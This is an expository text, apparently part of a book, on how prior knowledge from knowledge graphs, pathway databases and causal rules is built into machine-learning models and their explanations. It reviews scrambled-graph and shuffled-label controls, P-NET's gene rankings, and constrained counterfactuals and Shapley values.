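There is better evidence that the ontology helps the model predict. Choi and colleagues trained the same model with five randomly chosen ancestors for each code instead of the real ones. This randomised-knowledge control tests whether the content of the ontology matters. With a tenth of the heart failure data, the AUC was 0.798 with the real ontology, 0.764 with random ancestors and 0.781 with neither. With all the data, the figures were 0.845, 0.823 and 0.831.

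Attention may not be the best way to use the ontology, though. For predicting the next diagnoses of intensive-care patients, replacing each diagnosis code with its parent in the ontology worked better than the basic version of GRAM at every level of rarity. A version of GRAM with better starting embeddings beat this replacement on rarer diagnoses but not on common ones. Replacement did worse than GRAM at predicting heart failure, but it is much easier to explain.

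### What happens when researchers scramble the graph

If a model reasons along a graph's edges, false edges should damage its predictions. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained question-answering and recommendation models on real graphs, then altered every edge and tested the models again without retraining them. The question-answering models used ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts such as "children are found in classrooms".

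The researchers altered the graphs in five ways. In the first three, they swapped the relations of random pairs of edges, gave each edge the least plausible relation available, or rewired each edge to join entities that had not been neighbours. In the fourth, they deleted all but ten edges. In the fifth, they trained a program to find implausible relations that would keep performance high. The table gives results for one question-answering model, MHGRN, on two sets of questions, and for one film recommender, RippleNet.

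| Graph during the test | OpenBookQA, accuracy (%) | CommonsenseQA, accuracy (%) | MovieLens, AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a model without a graph) | 62.0 | 53.4 | 91.3 |
| Original | 68.0 | 57.2 | 97.5 |
| Relations swapped | 67.3 | 53.4 | 97.5 |
| Least plausible relations | 67.6 | 52.2 | 97.5 |
| Edges rewired | 67.0 | 52.2 | 93.4 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 67.6 | 51.0 | 90.2 |
| Relations chosen by the program | 67.7 | 55.5 | 97.3 |

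On OpenBookQA, hardly any of the researchers' changes to the graph affected the model's performance much. The program's version of the graph was nonsense by their measures. The average plausibility of its edges fell from 0.93 to 0.25, and a score for structural similarity to the original fell from 1 to 0.09. Deleting almost the entire graph reduced the model's six-point advantage by only 0.4 points, so the model can't have gained that advantage by looking up facts during the test. Training with a graph probably changed how it handled the text.

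RippleNet needed the links in the knowledge graph, since it lost most of its advantage when they were rewired, but it didn't need the relation labels on them. If it recommends a film that shares a director with one the user liked, the connection between the films may well have affected the recommendation, but the label "director" probably didn't.

CommonsenseQA is a partial exception, because swapping relations there removed the graph's whole advantage, so the model was using them. The questions came from ConceptNet, which makes the graph unusually relevant. Raman and colleagues describe the graph altered by the program as only slightly worse than the original, but it lost nearly half of the advantage. The program searched for harmless changes, so its success shows that a misleading graph can work well, but not that ordinary errors do no damage.

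Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a model's answers to individual questions changed, because it can get different questions right and still have the same score. Raman and colleagues also suggest a more favourable reading, that these models tolerate noisy graphs, which would be useful where cleaning a graph is impractical. That tolerance would help accuracy, but it wouldn't make the paths better explanations.

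Three people also rated the paths that MHGRN gave most attention to, for questions it had answered correctly. For a question about which cards someone chose instead of printed ones, the original path was "print is the antonym of handwritten" and the altered path was "print does not desire handwritten". On a scale from 0 to 1, the original graph's paths averaged only about 0.36 for making sense and about 0.1 for relevance to the question. The raters agreed only slightly, but the low scores suggest that many of the original paths weren't plausible.

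Later work supports this. In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that a very simple program based on counting in the graph beat all the existing graph modules on both sets of questions. Those modules may therefore have been doing little more than counting.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KG4RecEval*, tested ten recommenders on four datasets, retraining them on each altered graph so the models could adapt. When they replaced both entities and the relation in a growing share of the facts, only KGIN got steadily worse. The others kept between 87% and 102% of their original score, which measures how near the top of the list the first suitable item appears. On Amazon book data, eight of the ten did better when a graph of users' past choices replaced the knowledge graph. But KGRec fell from 0.67 to 0.36 on film data when the researchers removed everything except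 links from each film to itself, so some combinations of model and data do depend on the graph. Wang and colleagues' film system might rely on its graph more than these ten do, because it scores whole paths and they don't.

### Language models that follow paths

Language models can now explore a knowledge graph to answer a question. In *Reasoning on Graphs* (2023), the model plans a sequence of relations, then retrieves the paths that fit the plan and answers from them. The paper describes this reasoning as faithful and interpretable. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) restricts the words the model can produce so that the paths it writes match the graph. This guards against invented paths, but the model may still get the answer from its training data and produce a real path that played no part in it.

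*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) gives the example question "Which American directors have worked with actors who won the Best Actor Oscar?" Existing systems search the graph for the actors and directors but let the language model decide from memory which directors are American. The model might then include Tom Hooper, who is British. The path from the Oscar to Hooper is real and readable, but it doesn't show the nationality check, which is the step that went wrong.

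Liu and colleagues score how much answers rely on the graph. An answer scores 1 if it came from a query to the graph, 0.5 if the language model chose it from candidates the graph supplied, and 0 if the model answered from memory. On a set of complicated questions, two earlier systems using the older model GPT-4.1-mini averaged 30% and 37%. Liu and colleagues' system, which also looks up conditions such as nationality in the graph, reached 69%.

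An advantage of their design is that when a query returns the final answer, the path produced it. But the language model chooses which relations to query, so the answer can still come from a badly chosen path. For the other systems, the score records only the stage at which the answer appeared and doesn't test whether a different graph would have led to a different answer.

Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) ran that kind of test in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*. Their language model explored a graph with search tools, then gave an answer and cited supporting entities. It typically visited about twelve entities and cited two. They removed parts of the graph and had the model start again, using 25 questions it couldn't answer from memory. They also tried an "evidence-first" version that had to submit its citations before its answer.

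| Change to the graph | Correct answers, basic version | Correct answers, evidence-first version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 80% |
| Cited entities removed | 36% | 32% |
| Same number of other entities removed at random | 84% | 76% |
| Only cited entities kept | 68% | 28% |
| Entities visited but not cited removed | 68% | 68% |

Removing the cited entities hurt performance far more than removing others, so they clearly mattered. This is much stronger evidence than a readable path. But the citations were incomplete, especially in the evidence-first version. It seldom succeeded with its cited entities alone, so making a model choose its evidence early evidently doesn't make that evidence sufficient.

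It is less clear whether the uncited entities influenced the answers. Removing them changed 32% of the basic version's answers, but removing random entities changed 31%, so ordinary variation between runs may explain much of the change. With 25 questions, the fall from 76% to 68% is a difference of only two questions.

Other measures test whether the graph supports what the model wrote. In *KG-TRACES* (2025), a language model tags each claim by its source, and the supplied paths supported 81% of the claims tagged as coming from the graph. A model could pass this test by citing relevant paths after deciding on its answer, or by citing everything it retrieved. The graph-based system in *Universal Pathologies, Conditional Consequences* (2026) cited 11 to 15 items per answer, fewer than a quarter of them correctly. That study also used language models to judge faithfulness, and one judge changed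 its verdict on 41% of items when the researchers changed the retrieval software. A model can also answer well without the graph. In an experiment by Ahmad and Khan, cited in *OntoKG-EQ* (2026), turning off graph retrieval removed all traceable evidence but left the wording of the answers as accurate as before.

### Graphs with missing or wrong facts

Real knowledge graphs are incomplete. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) removed facts from the graph, and every graph-based system it tested got worse. In *Divide by Question, Conquer by Agent* (2025), accuracy fell steadily as more of the paths that supported the answers were removed. These drops are mildly reassuring about faithfulness, because missing facts wouldn't affect a system that answered purely from memory. In *Explore-over-Graph*, the language model alone also did much worse than the full system.

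An explanation becomes less reliable when the system fills gaps in the knowledge graph. According to *Plan Then Retrieve* (2025), an earlier system called GoG relies only on the language model's memory for missing facts, whereas the paper's own system searches the web. Unless the system marks remembered facts, a reader can't tell them from facts in the graph when both appear in the same path. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) therefore measures separately whether an added edge is correct and whether a source passage supports it. A correct edge without a source is of little use to an auditor.

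False facts in a graph are a different problem from missing ones, because they can contradict what the model learned in training. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) creates this conflict by training a model on an artificial graph, then supplying one altered relation and asking a question that requires both that relation and one learned in training. A model that follows the graph faithfully will repeat the graph's errors, so a team that wants faithful explanations also has to keep the graph accurate.

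### Checks that a developer can run

The simplest check is to delete the cited path and see whether the prediction changes. The developer should also delete random paths of the same length, and rerun the system with the graph intact, to learn how often predictions change anyway. If the prediction stays the same without the cited path, another path may be supporting it, as in the *Shakespeare in Love* example. Deleting every path through Tom Wilkinson would be a fairer test of whether the prediction depended on him. *MissDiag* (2026) makes the test gradual by removing a chosen share of the edges that support an answer, always leaving at least one.

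Swapping relations in the knowledge graph tests whether the relation named in an explanation affected the recommendation. A developer can freeze the model, swap relations such as "directed by" and "music by" on random edges, and compare individual recommendations before and after. If the system recommends the same film with the same score but its explanation now cites the composer instead of the director, the relation had no effect on the recommendation.

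Planting a false fact is also a useful way to test whether a language model uses the graph. If the developer changes Tom Hooper's nationality to American in a test copy, a system that looks up nationality there should add Hooper to its answer, while one that relies on what it learned in training may leave him out.

Comparing the model with one trained on a scrambled graph takes longer because it requires retraining. The scrambled graph should keep every entity and its number of links, so that a model that only counts links does equally well with either graph. If the scrambled graph works as well as the real one, the developer has no grounds for presenting the real graph's paths as reasons for a prediction. If the real graph works better, as the real ontology did for GRAM, its content helped overall, but each cited path still has to pass the deletion test.

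## Wiring a network to match known genes and pathways

A database of relations can also determine how a neural network is wired. Biologists have built many such networks from databases of pathways, which are groups of genes and other molecules that carry out a task together, such as repairing DNA. Each hidden unit stands for a gene or a pathway, and two units are connected only where the database records a relation. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 papers on these networks, more than half of them about cancer. Researchers hope to find the units that matter most in a trained network and learn from them which genes and pathways drive a disease.

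### A mask over the weights

Developers usually start with an ordinary layer, in which every gene has a weight for every pathway, and multiply the weights by a mask of ones and zeros. Suppose a database lists genes A and B under "cell cycle" and genes B, C and D under "DNA repair". In this table, the first number in each pair is for the cell cycle and the second is for DNA repair:

| Gene | Mask | Weights | Masked weights |
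|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5, 0 |
| B | 1, 1 | 1.0, −0.4 | 1.0, −0.4 |
| C | 0, 1 | 0.7, 0.8 | 0, 0.8 |
| D | 0, 1 | −0.3, 0.6 | 0, 0.6 |

If a patient has mutations in A and C, the cell-cycle unit receives 0.5 and the DNA-repair unit receives 0.8. Without the mask they would receive 1.2 and 1.7, because both genes would feed both pathways. Training can adjust the five remaining weights, but the three zeros never change. The output of the whole layer is:

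y = f[(M ∗ W)ᵀx + b]

Here M is the mask, W holds the weights, ∗ multiplies matching entries, x is the input and b holds the biases. The function f maps each result into a fixed range, such as −1 to 1.

The mask strictly limits which genes a unit can respond to, but not how the unit combines them. Training doesn't force the "DNA repair" unit to measure DNA repair, just as it doesn't force the "snow" and "soil" stores in the river models to track snow and soil. These networks also start with random weights, unlike Towell and Shavlik's, whose initial weights matched their rules.

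### Reading a trained network as biology

Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) introduced P-NET, one of the best-known wired networks, in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*. They used data from 680 patients with primary tumours and 333 with advanced cancer that resisted hormone treatment. P-NET predicts which kind a patient has from whether each gene in the tumour has mutated, gained copies or lost copies.

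P-NET has 9,229 gene units, then five layers of pathways from the Reactome database, ordered from specific processes to general ones. Elmarakeby and colleagues report 3,007 pathways, while a later team that reran their code reports 3,073. The mask leaves about 71,000 weights, compared with more than 270 million in a fully connected network with the same units. P-NET reached an AUC of 0.93. An ordinary network with the same number of weights did worse, but the difference was statistically significant only with up to 500 training examples.

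Elmarakeby and colleagues measured each unit's importance with an attribution method called DeepLIFT. It compares the network's output for a patient with its output for a reference input, and divides the difference among the units of a layer. If the output is 0.3 for the reference input and 0.9 for the patient, the scores in each layer add up to 0.6. The researchers added up each unit's scores over the test patients and took the absolute value of the total. A unit that raises the prediction for some patients and lowers it for others can therefore seem unimportant.

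Several of the top genes, such as AR (the androgen receptor) and TP53, were already known to be involved in advanced prostate cancer. A less expected one was MDM4. Elmarakeby and colleagues noticed it while following a group of important pathways related to TP53, a gene that suppresses tumours and that MDM4 can block. Three kinds of laboratory evidence supported the finding:

- In an earlier screen of 17,255 gene sequences, prostate cancer cells that made extra MDM4 were better able to resist enzalutamide, a drug that blocks male hormones.
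- When the researchers used gene editing to disable MDM4 in four lines of prostate cancer cells, the cells' viability fell by about 50–80%.
- A drug that inhibits MDM4 worked better on cells with a normal TP53 gene than on cells with a mutated one, as one would expect if it works by releasing TP53. (The drug also inhibits a related protein, MDM2.)

A 2026 review, *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer*, still presents MDM4 as a potential drug target that P-NET revealed.

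These experiments are good evidence that MDM4 matters to prostate cancer cells, but weaker evidence for the value of the wiring. Extra copies of MDM4 were much more common in the advanced tumours, so a simple count could also have identified the gene. The experiments also did not test whether the pathway units represent pathways. They tested a single gene, and what its unit represents was already clear because the unit receives only that gene's data.

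Information in P-NET can also bypass the pathways, because the network makes a prediction after every hidden layer and averages these predictions. The gene layer therefore affects the result directly as well as through the pathway units.

### The ranking changes when the network is retrained

In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) retrained P-NET 50 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. The new networks predicted about as well as the original, so there was no reason to trust one network's importance ranking over another's. Many importance scores stayed similar, but others changed. In the fifth and sixth layers, for example, the original network's most important unit ranked second in the retrained networks.

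Another wired network, DTox, predicts whether chemicals are toxic. Its importance scores were far less stable, with correlations between two training runs ranging from 0.98 to −0.98. At −0.98, the units that scored highest in one run generally scored lowest in the other.

An earlier study by Fortelny and Bock (2020), *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, shows how this can happen. They simulated a network in which two hidden units had access to equally useful information. Because the network could use either one, when training gave one a high weight, it tended to give the other a low weight. Across repeated trainings, the two weights had a correlation of −0.79.

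They addressed this with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network can't depend on any one of them. With dropout, both units received similar weights, and the correlation rose to 0.99. Switching off random inputs as well helped distinguish units with several informative genes from units with only one.

Fortelny and Bock then tested dropout on data from real immune cells. Their network predicts from a cell's gene activity whether something has stimulated its T cell receptor, which detects signs of infection. The hidden units stand for proteins that pass signals through the cell or switch genes on and off. With 10% dropout, the median correlation between the weights from different training runs rose from 0.737 to 0.912, while the median AUC fell only from 0.984 to 0.982.

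Dropout therefore makes a ranking more repeatable with almost no drawback. But a repeatable ranking can still be wrong if every training run produces the same error.

### Importance also depends on a unit's position

Some units in a wired network have far more connections than others, so they receive more information. In another of Fortelny and Bock's simulations, one unit had eight units feeding into it and another had two. All the inputs were equally informative, but the unit with eight received a higher weight.

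Esser-Skala and Fortelny used two controls to look for this bias in P-NET. In the equal-input control, they altered the data so that every gene was mutated and amplified in every metastatic cancer and normal in every primary one. Each gene then perfectly predicted whether a cancer was metastatic, so there was no reason to rank one above another. Some units still scored much higher than others, and the same ones did each time the researchers retrained the network.

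The shuffled-label control used the real genetic data but labelled patients as primary or metastatic at random. The network now had nothing real to learn, and its AUC on new patients was close to 0.5. Its importance scores were again consistent across retrainings and about as large as those from the real labels. Their correlation with the real scores was 0.48, compared with 0.25 for the equal-input control. P-NET's ranking would therefore have looked somewhat similar even if it had contained no information about which cancers had spread.

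A unit's score closely followed how many other units feed into it, directly or indirectly, and how many of the network's shortest paths pass through it. Elmarakeby and colleagues had foreseen part of this problem and divided the scores of exceptionally well-connected units by their number of connections. But that adjustment counts only direct connections, and the bias remained. Databases record more relations for heavily studied genes, so a gene may score highly partly because biologists have studied it more.

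Esser-Skala and Fortelny propose a correction. They put both sets of scores on the same scale, average each over the retrained networks, and subtract:

corrected score = score with real labels − score with shuffled labels

For example, a unit that scores 5 with real labels and 4.5 with shuffled labels gets 0.5, so it ranks below a unit that scores 3 with real labels and 1 with shuffled labels, which gets 2.

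After the correction, AR remained far more important than its position would predict, and MDM4 also kept a positive score, but TP53's score was negative. TP53's high rank in P-NET is therefore not evidence of its importance, because the network would have ranked it highly anyway. The gene may still be relevant, since earlier research links it to advanced prostate cancer.

The researchers also trained P-NET separately on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancers, and compared the scores. The correlations between cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction, and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. The high correlations before the correction suggest that the network would produce similar explanations for almost any cancer. Esser-Skala and Fortelny conclude from the drop that the corrected scores are more specific to each disease, but the scores could also agree less because they are noisier,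 and some genes matter in several cancers.

Fortelny and Bock's immune-cell study provides better evidence for this type of correction, because biologists already know many of the proteins involved. Before correction, networks with randomly shuffled connections highlighted known proteins about as well as the real network did. After a correction based on equal inputs, the real network was among the best, and the shuffled networks that did equally well were those most similar to it.

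Few developers run such checks. Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 wired models and found only one whose developers had trained it repeatedly and one whose developers had compared its explanations with those from shuffled labels.

### Scrambling the pathways

The controls described so far changed the data or the labels. In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) instead changed the biological knowledge built into the model. They suspected that pathway models predict well because having few connections makes them less likely to fit noise, not because the connections are biologically correct.

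They listed 20 models but could compare only 15, because two had no available code and three lacked the necessary data. For each of the 15, they replaced the recorded relations with random ones while keeping the same number of connections. They then trained both versions on 20 different splits of the data. The table shows the average results for five models. The C-index is the share of patient pairs that a model ranks correctly by survival, and R² is the share of the variation that it explains.

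| Model | What it predicts | Measure | Real pathways | Scrambled pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Whether prostate cancer has spread | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| DeepKEGG | Whether cancer returns | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| PathDNN | Response to drugs | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |

The scrambled versions of the last three models did significantly better than the real ones, but only slightly. The other 12 models showed no significant difference. The biology may still have helped them, but any benefit must have been small. P-NET, for instance, did slightly worse on average under all three ways of scrambling it.

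The researchers tried 30 different scrambles on five of the models and got similar averages, so the result was not due to one lucky scramble. Their method preserved the number of genes in each pathway but not the number of pathways for each gene, so the scrambled models lost even the indirect hint that a gene in many pathways is probably important.

Caranzano and colleagues also compared which genes and other input features the models relied on. In DeepKEGG, the 100 most important features included 21 with known links to tumours when the pathways were real, and 20 when they were scrambled. Both versions of PINNet gave significantly more importance to genes with known links to Alzheimer's disease. In two other models, the correlations between the real and scrambled versions' input rankings were 0.4 and 0.56. These correlations are hard to judge without knowing how well two training runs of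 the same model would agree. That agreement can be poor, as it was for DTox.

If a scrambled network predicts equally well, a team can't use its model's accuracy as evidence that the wiring is right. The feature comparison also suggests that people don't need real pathways to find the important genes. But that comparison covers only the inputs, and the main attraction of a wired network is that its hidden units have names. Those names are meaningless in a scrambled network, because its "DNA repair" unit receives an arbitrary set of genes. The experiment doesn't show whether the "DNA repair" unit in the real network tracks DNA repair. To find out, researchers would need to compare the unit's output with a separate measurement of DNA repair in the same patients.

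### Incomplete databases and weak readouts

The databases may be at fault. Caranzano and colleagues point out that pathway databases cover only some genes, so a wired network may have to leave out an important one. The databases also describe fixed pathways, although diseases can change how pathways work. Selby and colleagues add that most wired networks record only that a gene belongs to a pathway, and often omit whether it activates or suppresses other members.

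Some designs let the network learn connections that are not in the database. *Knowledge-Informed Machine Learning for Cancer Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2024) suggests combining a part wired from known relations with a part that learns its connections from data. Selby and colleagues describe PathExpSurv, a model that first trains with only the known connections and then adds the missing ones. Any new connection that keeps a substantial weight may indicate a relation missing from the database. However, extra connections make the units' names less reliable, because a pathway unit can then respond to genes outside its pathway.

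Another possibility is that the networks learn the right things but researchers misinterpret them. Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, tested P-NET's gene ranking on a problem with a known answer. The team, which included some of P-NET's original developers, randomly divided real prostate cancer patients into two groups. They altered the data so that one gene was mutated more often in one group, then trained P-NET to tell the groups apart.

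Whenever P-NET did better than chance, it ranked the altered gene first. It failed when mutations were very rare, missing even a strong difference between the groups if only one patient in 1,000 in the unaltered group had the mutation. When the researchers made no change, the chosen gene still tended to rank higher if its mutations were common. A ranking from a network that predicts no better than chance is therefore meaningless, even if the top genes look familiar.

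In a further test with real data, they added inherited variants to the tumour mutations. The predictions didn't improve, but BRCA2, which has known inherited variants that promote the spread of prostate cancer, rose from 388th to 78th of 4,854 genes. Added information can evidently improve an explanation without improving accuracy, so comparing accuracy may miss some of its value. But these tests again concern genes and not pathways.

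### Studies in which the biology helped

Some researchers have found that networks wired to match known biology predict better than randomly wired ones. In *Reusability report* (2023), Pedersen and colleagues compared P-NET with random networks that had equally few connections, training 30 models from different starting weights. According to Selby and colleagues, the random networks were clearly worse. Fortelny and Bock's shuffled networks also generally predicted worse than the original.

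It isn't clear why Pedersen and colleagues found a difference in P-NET when Caranzano and colleagues did not. The method of scrambling may explain this, since a random network that also changes the size of each pathway loses more than the biological information. Pedersen and colleagues also found that how they combined different types of genetic data affected performance more than random wiring did.

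Selby and colleagues view wired networks favourably overall, but they found that only 22 of the papers compared a new model with another biologically informed one. They also conclude that no study has definitively shown that the hidden units' activity reflects both the data and the built-in biology.

The clearest recent evidence that biological content can matter comes from a different kind of model, one that learns from DNA sequences. Such models normally train by predicting hidden or upcoming letters of DNA. *VANDAM* (Levy, Larey and colleagues, October 2026) adds physical knowledge by also training them to predict six properties of each stretch of DNA, such as how much it curves and how easily its two strands separate. The correct values come from established formulas.

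To test whether the content of this knowledge mattered, the researchers replaced the six properties in two ways. In one test, they used general statistics of the sequence, such as how far it can be compressed. In the other, they kept the same formulas but scrambled the table of DNA shapes, so that each five-letter sequence got the shape of another. The table below gives the average AUC over eight tasks, such as recognising harmful mutations.

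| Extra training task | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.605 |
| Real molecular properties | 0.638 |
| General sequence statistics | 0.604 |
| Properties from the scrambled table | 0.591 |

Only the real properties helped. In a second experiment, the model also received the shape of the DNA around each letter as an input, and trained on labelled examples. Replacing those shapes with random numbers lowered the average AUC by 0.039. Scrambling the six properties lowered it by 0.011, and replacing them with general statistics lowered it by 0.016. The researchers ran these controls on only one small model with eight million parameters, but VANDAM also improved most results on three other models.

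These results show that a scrambled control can detect useful biological knowledge when it is there. They don't contradict Caranzano and colleagues, because VANDAM has no pathway wiring. The knowledge VANDAM relies on may also be easier to use, since the formulas give a value for any DNA sequence, while pathway databases have gaps.

VANDAM's controls test performance but don't test interpretability. Its hidden units have no biological names, and the researchers did not examine whether people could understand its predictions better. They found that a simple separate model could predict six of eight other molecular properties more accurately from VANDAM's internal state than from an ordinary model's. As with concept activation vectors, this doesn't show that VANDAM uses the information in its own predictions.

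## Putting knowledge into the explanation method

A bank that buys a trained loan model may be unable to change its structure or retrain it, but the bank can still use prior knowledge to explain the model's decisions. That knowledge might include which changes an applicant could make, which features cause others, or which terms a customer will understand.

### Counterfactuals that obey a rule

A counterfactual method searches for an input that is close to the real one but gets the desired prediction. With a term for prior knowledge, the search looks like this:

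c* = argmin_c [ loss(f(c), y′) + dist(x, c) + λK(x, c) ]

Here x is the real applicant, c is a hypothetical one, f is the model and y′ is the outcome the applicant wants. The loss is high if the model's output for c is still a refusal, and the distance measures how much c differs from x. K measures how badly the change from x to c breaks a known rule, and λ sets the weight of K.

Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant's income, in thousands of pounds, is at least their age minus 10. It would reject a 45-year-old who earns £30,000, because an applicant of that age needs £35,000. The model would approve the loan if the applicant earned £5,000 more or were five years younger.

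*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) divides each change by the feature's typical spread so that years can be compared with pounds. If the spread is 10 years for age and £5,000 for income, being 5 years younger is a distance of 0.5 and a £5,000 change in income is a distance of 1, so the search recommends being younger.

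*Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, 2019) uses a penalty for features that can only increase, and the penalty grows with the size of any decrease. In this example, the penalty is max(0, 45 − new age), which is 5 for the younger applicant and 0 for the richer one.

| Suggested change | Distance | Penalty | Total if λ = 0.05 | Total if λ = 1 |
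|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be five years younger | 0.5 | 5 | 0.75 | 5.5 |
| Earn £5,000 more | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This is a soft constraint, so the method can still choose the impossible suggestion if λ is small. For a hard constraint, the bank can search only among people aged 45 or over. Mothilal and colleagues' software lets users set a permitted range for each feature or list the features that may change.

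Some rules connect two features. For example, nobody can earn a master's degree without getting older. When Mothilal and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a model that predicts income, more than a third of those that changed a person's education were impossible. Most of these added a degree without increasing the person's age. They removed the impossible counterfactuals afterwards, but note that applying the rule during the search would be more efficient.

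Training data can't replace such rules. Mahajan and colleagues point out that many people of a given age have a master's degree, so a counterfactual person with one looks ordinary. But a dataset of separate people doesn't record how the real person could become the counterfactual one. In the researchers' test on income data, a method that only kept counterfactuals typical of the data obeyed the age rules about 40% of the time. They had made the test hard by selecting data in which high earners tended to be younger.

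They also propose a different distance for features with known causes. Suppose people usually spend 30% of their income on rent, and a counterfactual raises someone's monthly income from £3,000 to £4,000. An ordinary distance is smallest when the rent stays at £900. The causal distance is smallest when the rent rises to £1,200, the amount predicted from the new income, which makes the combination more realistic.

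If nobody can write the rules down, people can label suggestions as feasible or infeasible, and the method can learn from the labels. With 100 labelled examples, close to 80% of the suggestions obeyed the rule that age can't fall. But the researchers used that same rule to label the examples, so the result doesn't show whether real applicants could follow the advice. Someone with family commitments, for instance, may be unable to move to another city even though no general rule forbids it.

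### What a constraint can hide

Added knowledge can make an explanation more plausible but less faithful to the model. This is less of a concern for constrained counterfactuals, because anyone can run the model on the suggested input and see whether the prediction changes. Mothilal and colleagues point out that counterfactuals are direct outputs of the model, whereas LIME and similar methods approximate it. The age rule only restricts which inputs the search considers, so the model would in fact approve the same applicant with £5,000 more.

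However, the suggestion to be five years younger, though useless to the applicant, revealed that the model penalises age. An auditor would want to know that, but might never find out if they saw only the explanation constrained by the rule.

Mothilal and colleagues trained a model on American criminal records to predict whether people applying for bail would reoffend. For one African-American woman, the prediction would have changed if she had been white and everything else had stayed the same. She can't change her race, so a sensible constraint would rule out this counterfactual. But the counterfactual is strong evidence that the model treats people differently by race. A bank or court should therefore give constrained counterfactuals to the people it makes decisions about, and unconstrained ones to whoever checks the model.

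### Explanations in familiar terms

A change can be possible but still mean little to the person receiving the explanation. In *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022) imagine a patient whose predicted risk of diabetes would fall if they lowered their blood sugar by 0.5 grams per litre and ate 50 grams more carbohydrate. The patient might prefer to be told to run for 30 minutes longer and lose two kilograms.

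Jeyasothy and colleagues propose a general form for such methods. The search minimises a combination of two numbers, one for the explanation's ordinary faults and one for its incompatibility with the knowledge. For a surrogate model, the ordinary fault is how badly it imitates the original, and the incompatibility might be the number of unfamiliar features it uses. For counterfactuals, they use this cost:

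cost = (squared size of all changes) + λ × (squared size of changes to unfamiliar features)

Suppose a patient could get the desired prediction by changing either blood sugar by 2 scaled units or exercise by 3. Without prior knowledge, the search compares the squared changes, 4 and 9, and picks blood sugar. If blood sugar is unfamiliar and λ is 2, its score rises to 4 + 2 × 4 = 12, so the search picks exercise.

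The researchers compared this approach with an unrestricted search and with a strict one that could change only familiar features. To simulate the user's knowledge, they treated the features in a small decision tree as familiar. On breast cancer data, the strict search found no counterfactual for 11% of patients. The table gives averages for the other patients.

| Search | Squared size of all changes | Squared size of changes to unfamiliar features |
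|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| Penalty for unfamiliar features | 10.7 | 1.3 |
| Familiar features only | 22.4 | 0 |

The penalty removed most of the unfamiliar changes and made the counterfactuals only slightly more distant. On an artificial dataset, the strict search failed in 20% of cases, so a soft constraint is more practical here. The researchers chose λ to give interesting results. No real users took part, so the test doesn't show that anyone understood the explanations better.

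Limiting an explanation to familiar features is also riskier than ruling out impossible changes. If the model relies mainly on blood sugar, a patient who hears only about running and weight will misunderstand what it considers, even though each suggestion would work. Jeyasothy and colleagues note that one could reverse the penalty to favour features the user doesn't know about. That would suit a doctor who wants to learn from the model.

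### Causal knowledge in Shapley values

Knowledge about causes can also change how an attribution method divides credit among features. To calculate Shapley values, the method adds the features in every possible order, starting from the model's average prediction and ending at its actual prediction. The scores divide up the difference between the two predictions.

Suppose X₁ is 1 when a light switch is on, and X₂ is 1 when the lamp is lit. The switch always works, so the two values are identical, and each is 1 half the time. A model that predicts whether someone is in the room ignores X₁ and outputs the value of X₂. When both values are 1, the prediction is 1. The average prediction is 0.5, so the remaining 0.5 has to be divided between X₁ and X₂.

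The result depends on what the method does with a feature that it hasn't added yet:

- **Changing the inputs separately.** The method sets X₁ to 1 and draws X₂ at random, ignoring the connection between them. The average prediction stays at 0.5, so X₁ earns nothing. Setting X₂ to 1 raises the prediction to 1, whatever the order. The credits are (0, 0.5).
- **Conditional values.** If the switch is on, the lamp must be lit, so adding X₁ first raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1. Adding X₂ first does the same. Whichever comes first earns the whole 0.5, and the average over both orders is (0.25, 0.25).
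- **Causal ordering.** The method uses conditional values but allows only orders in which causes come before their effects. X₁ always comes first, so the credits are (0.5, 0).

The first result shows which inputs the model uses, information an engineer needs when looking for a fault. The conditional values show how much someone could learn about the prediction from each feature. The last result shows how much of the prediction someone could work out from the original cause, before seeing any of its effects.

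*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) introduced the version with causal ordering. It doesn't need a complete causal diagram. If people know only that one feature causes another, the method can average over all the feature orderings that put the cause first. It can also put effects before causes, which here would give (0, 0.5).

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records to predict who earns more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly low conditional value. When the researchers placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, sex got the highest score. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, so the conditional method had split the credit between sex and those features. A regulator worried about unequal outcomes would want the higher figure. But that figure doesn't show how much the network uses sex directly,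 because it also includes influence that passes through the other features.

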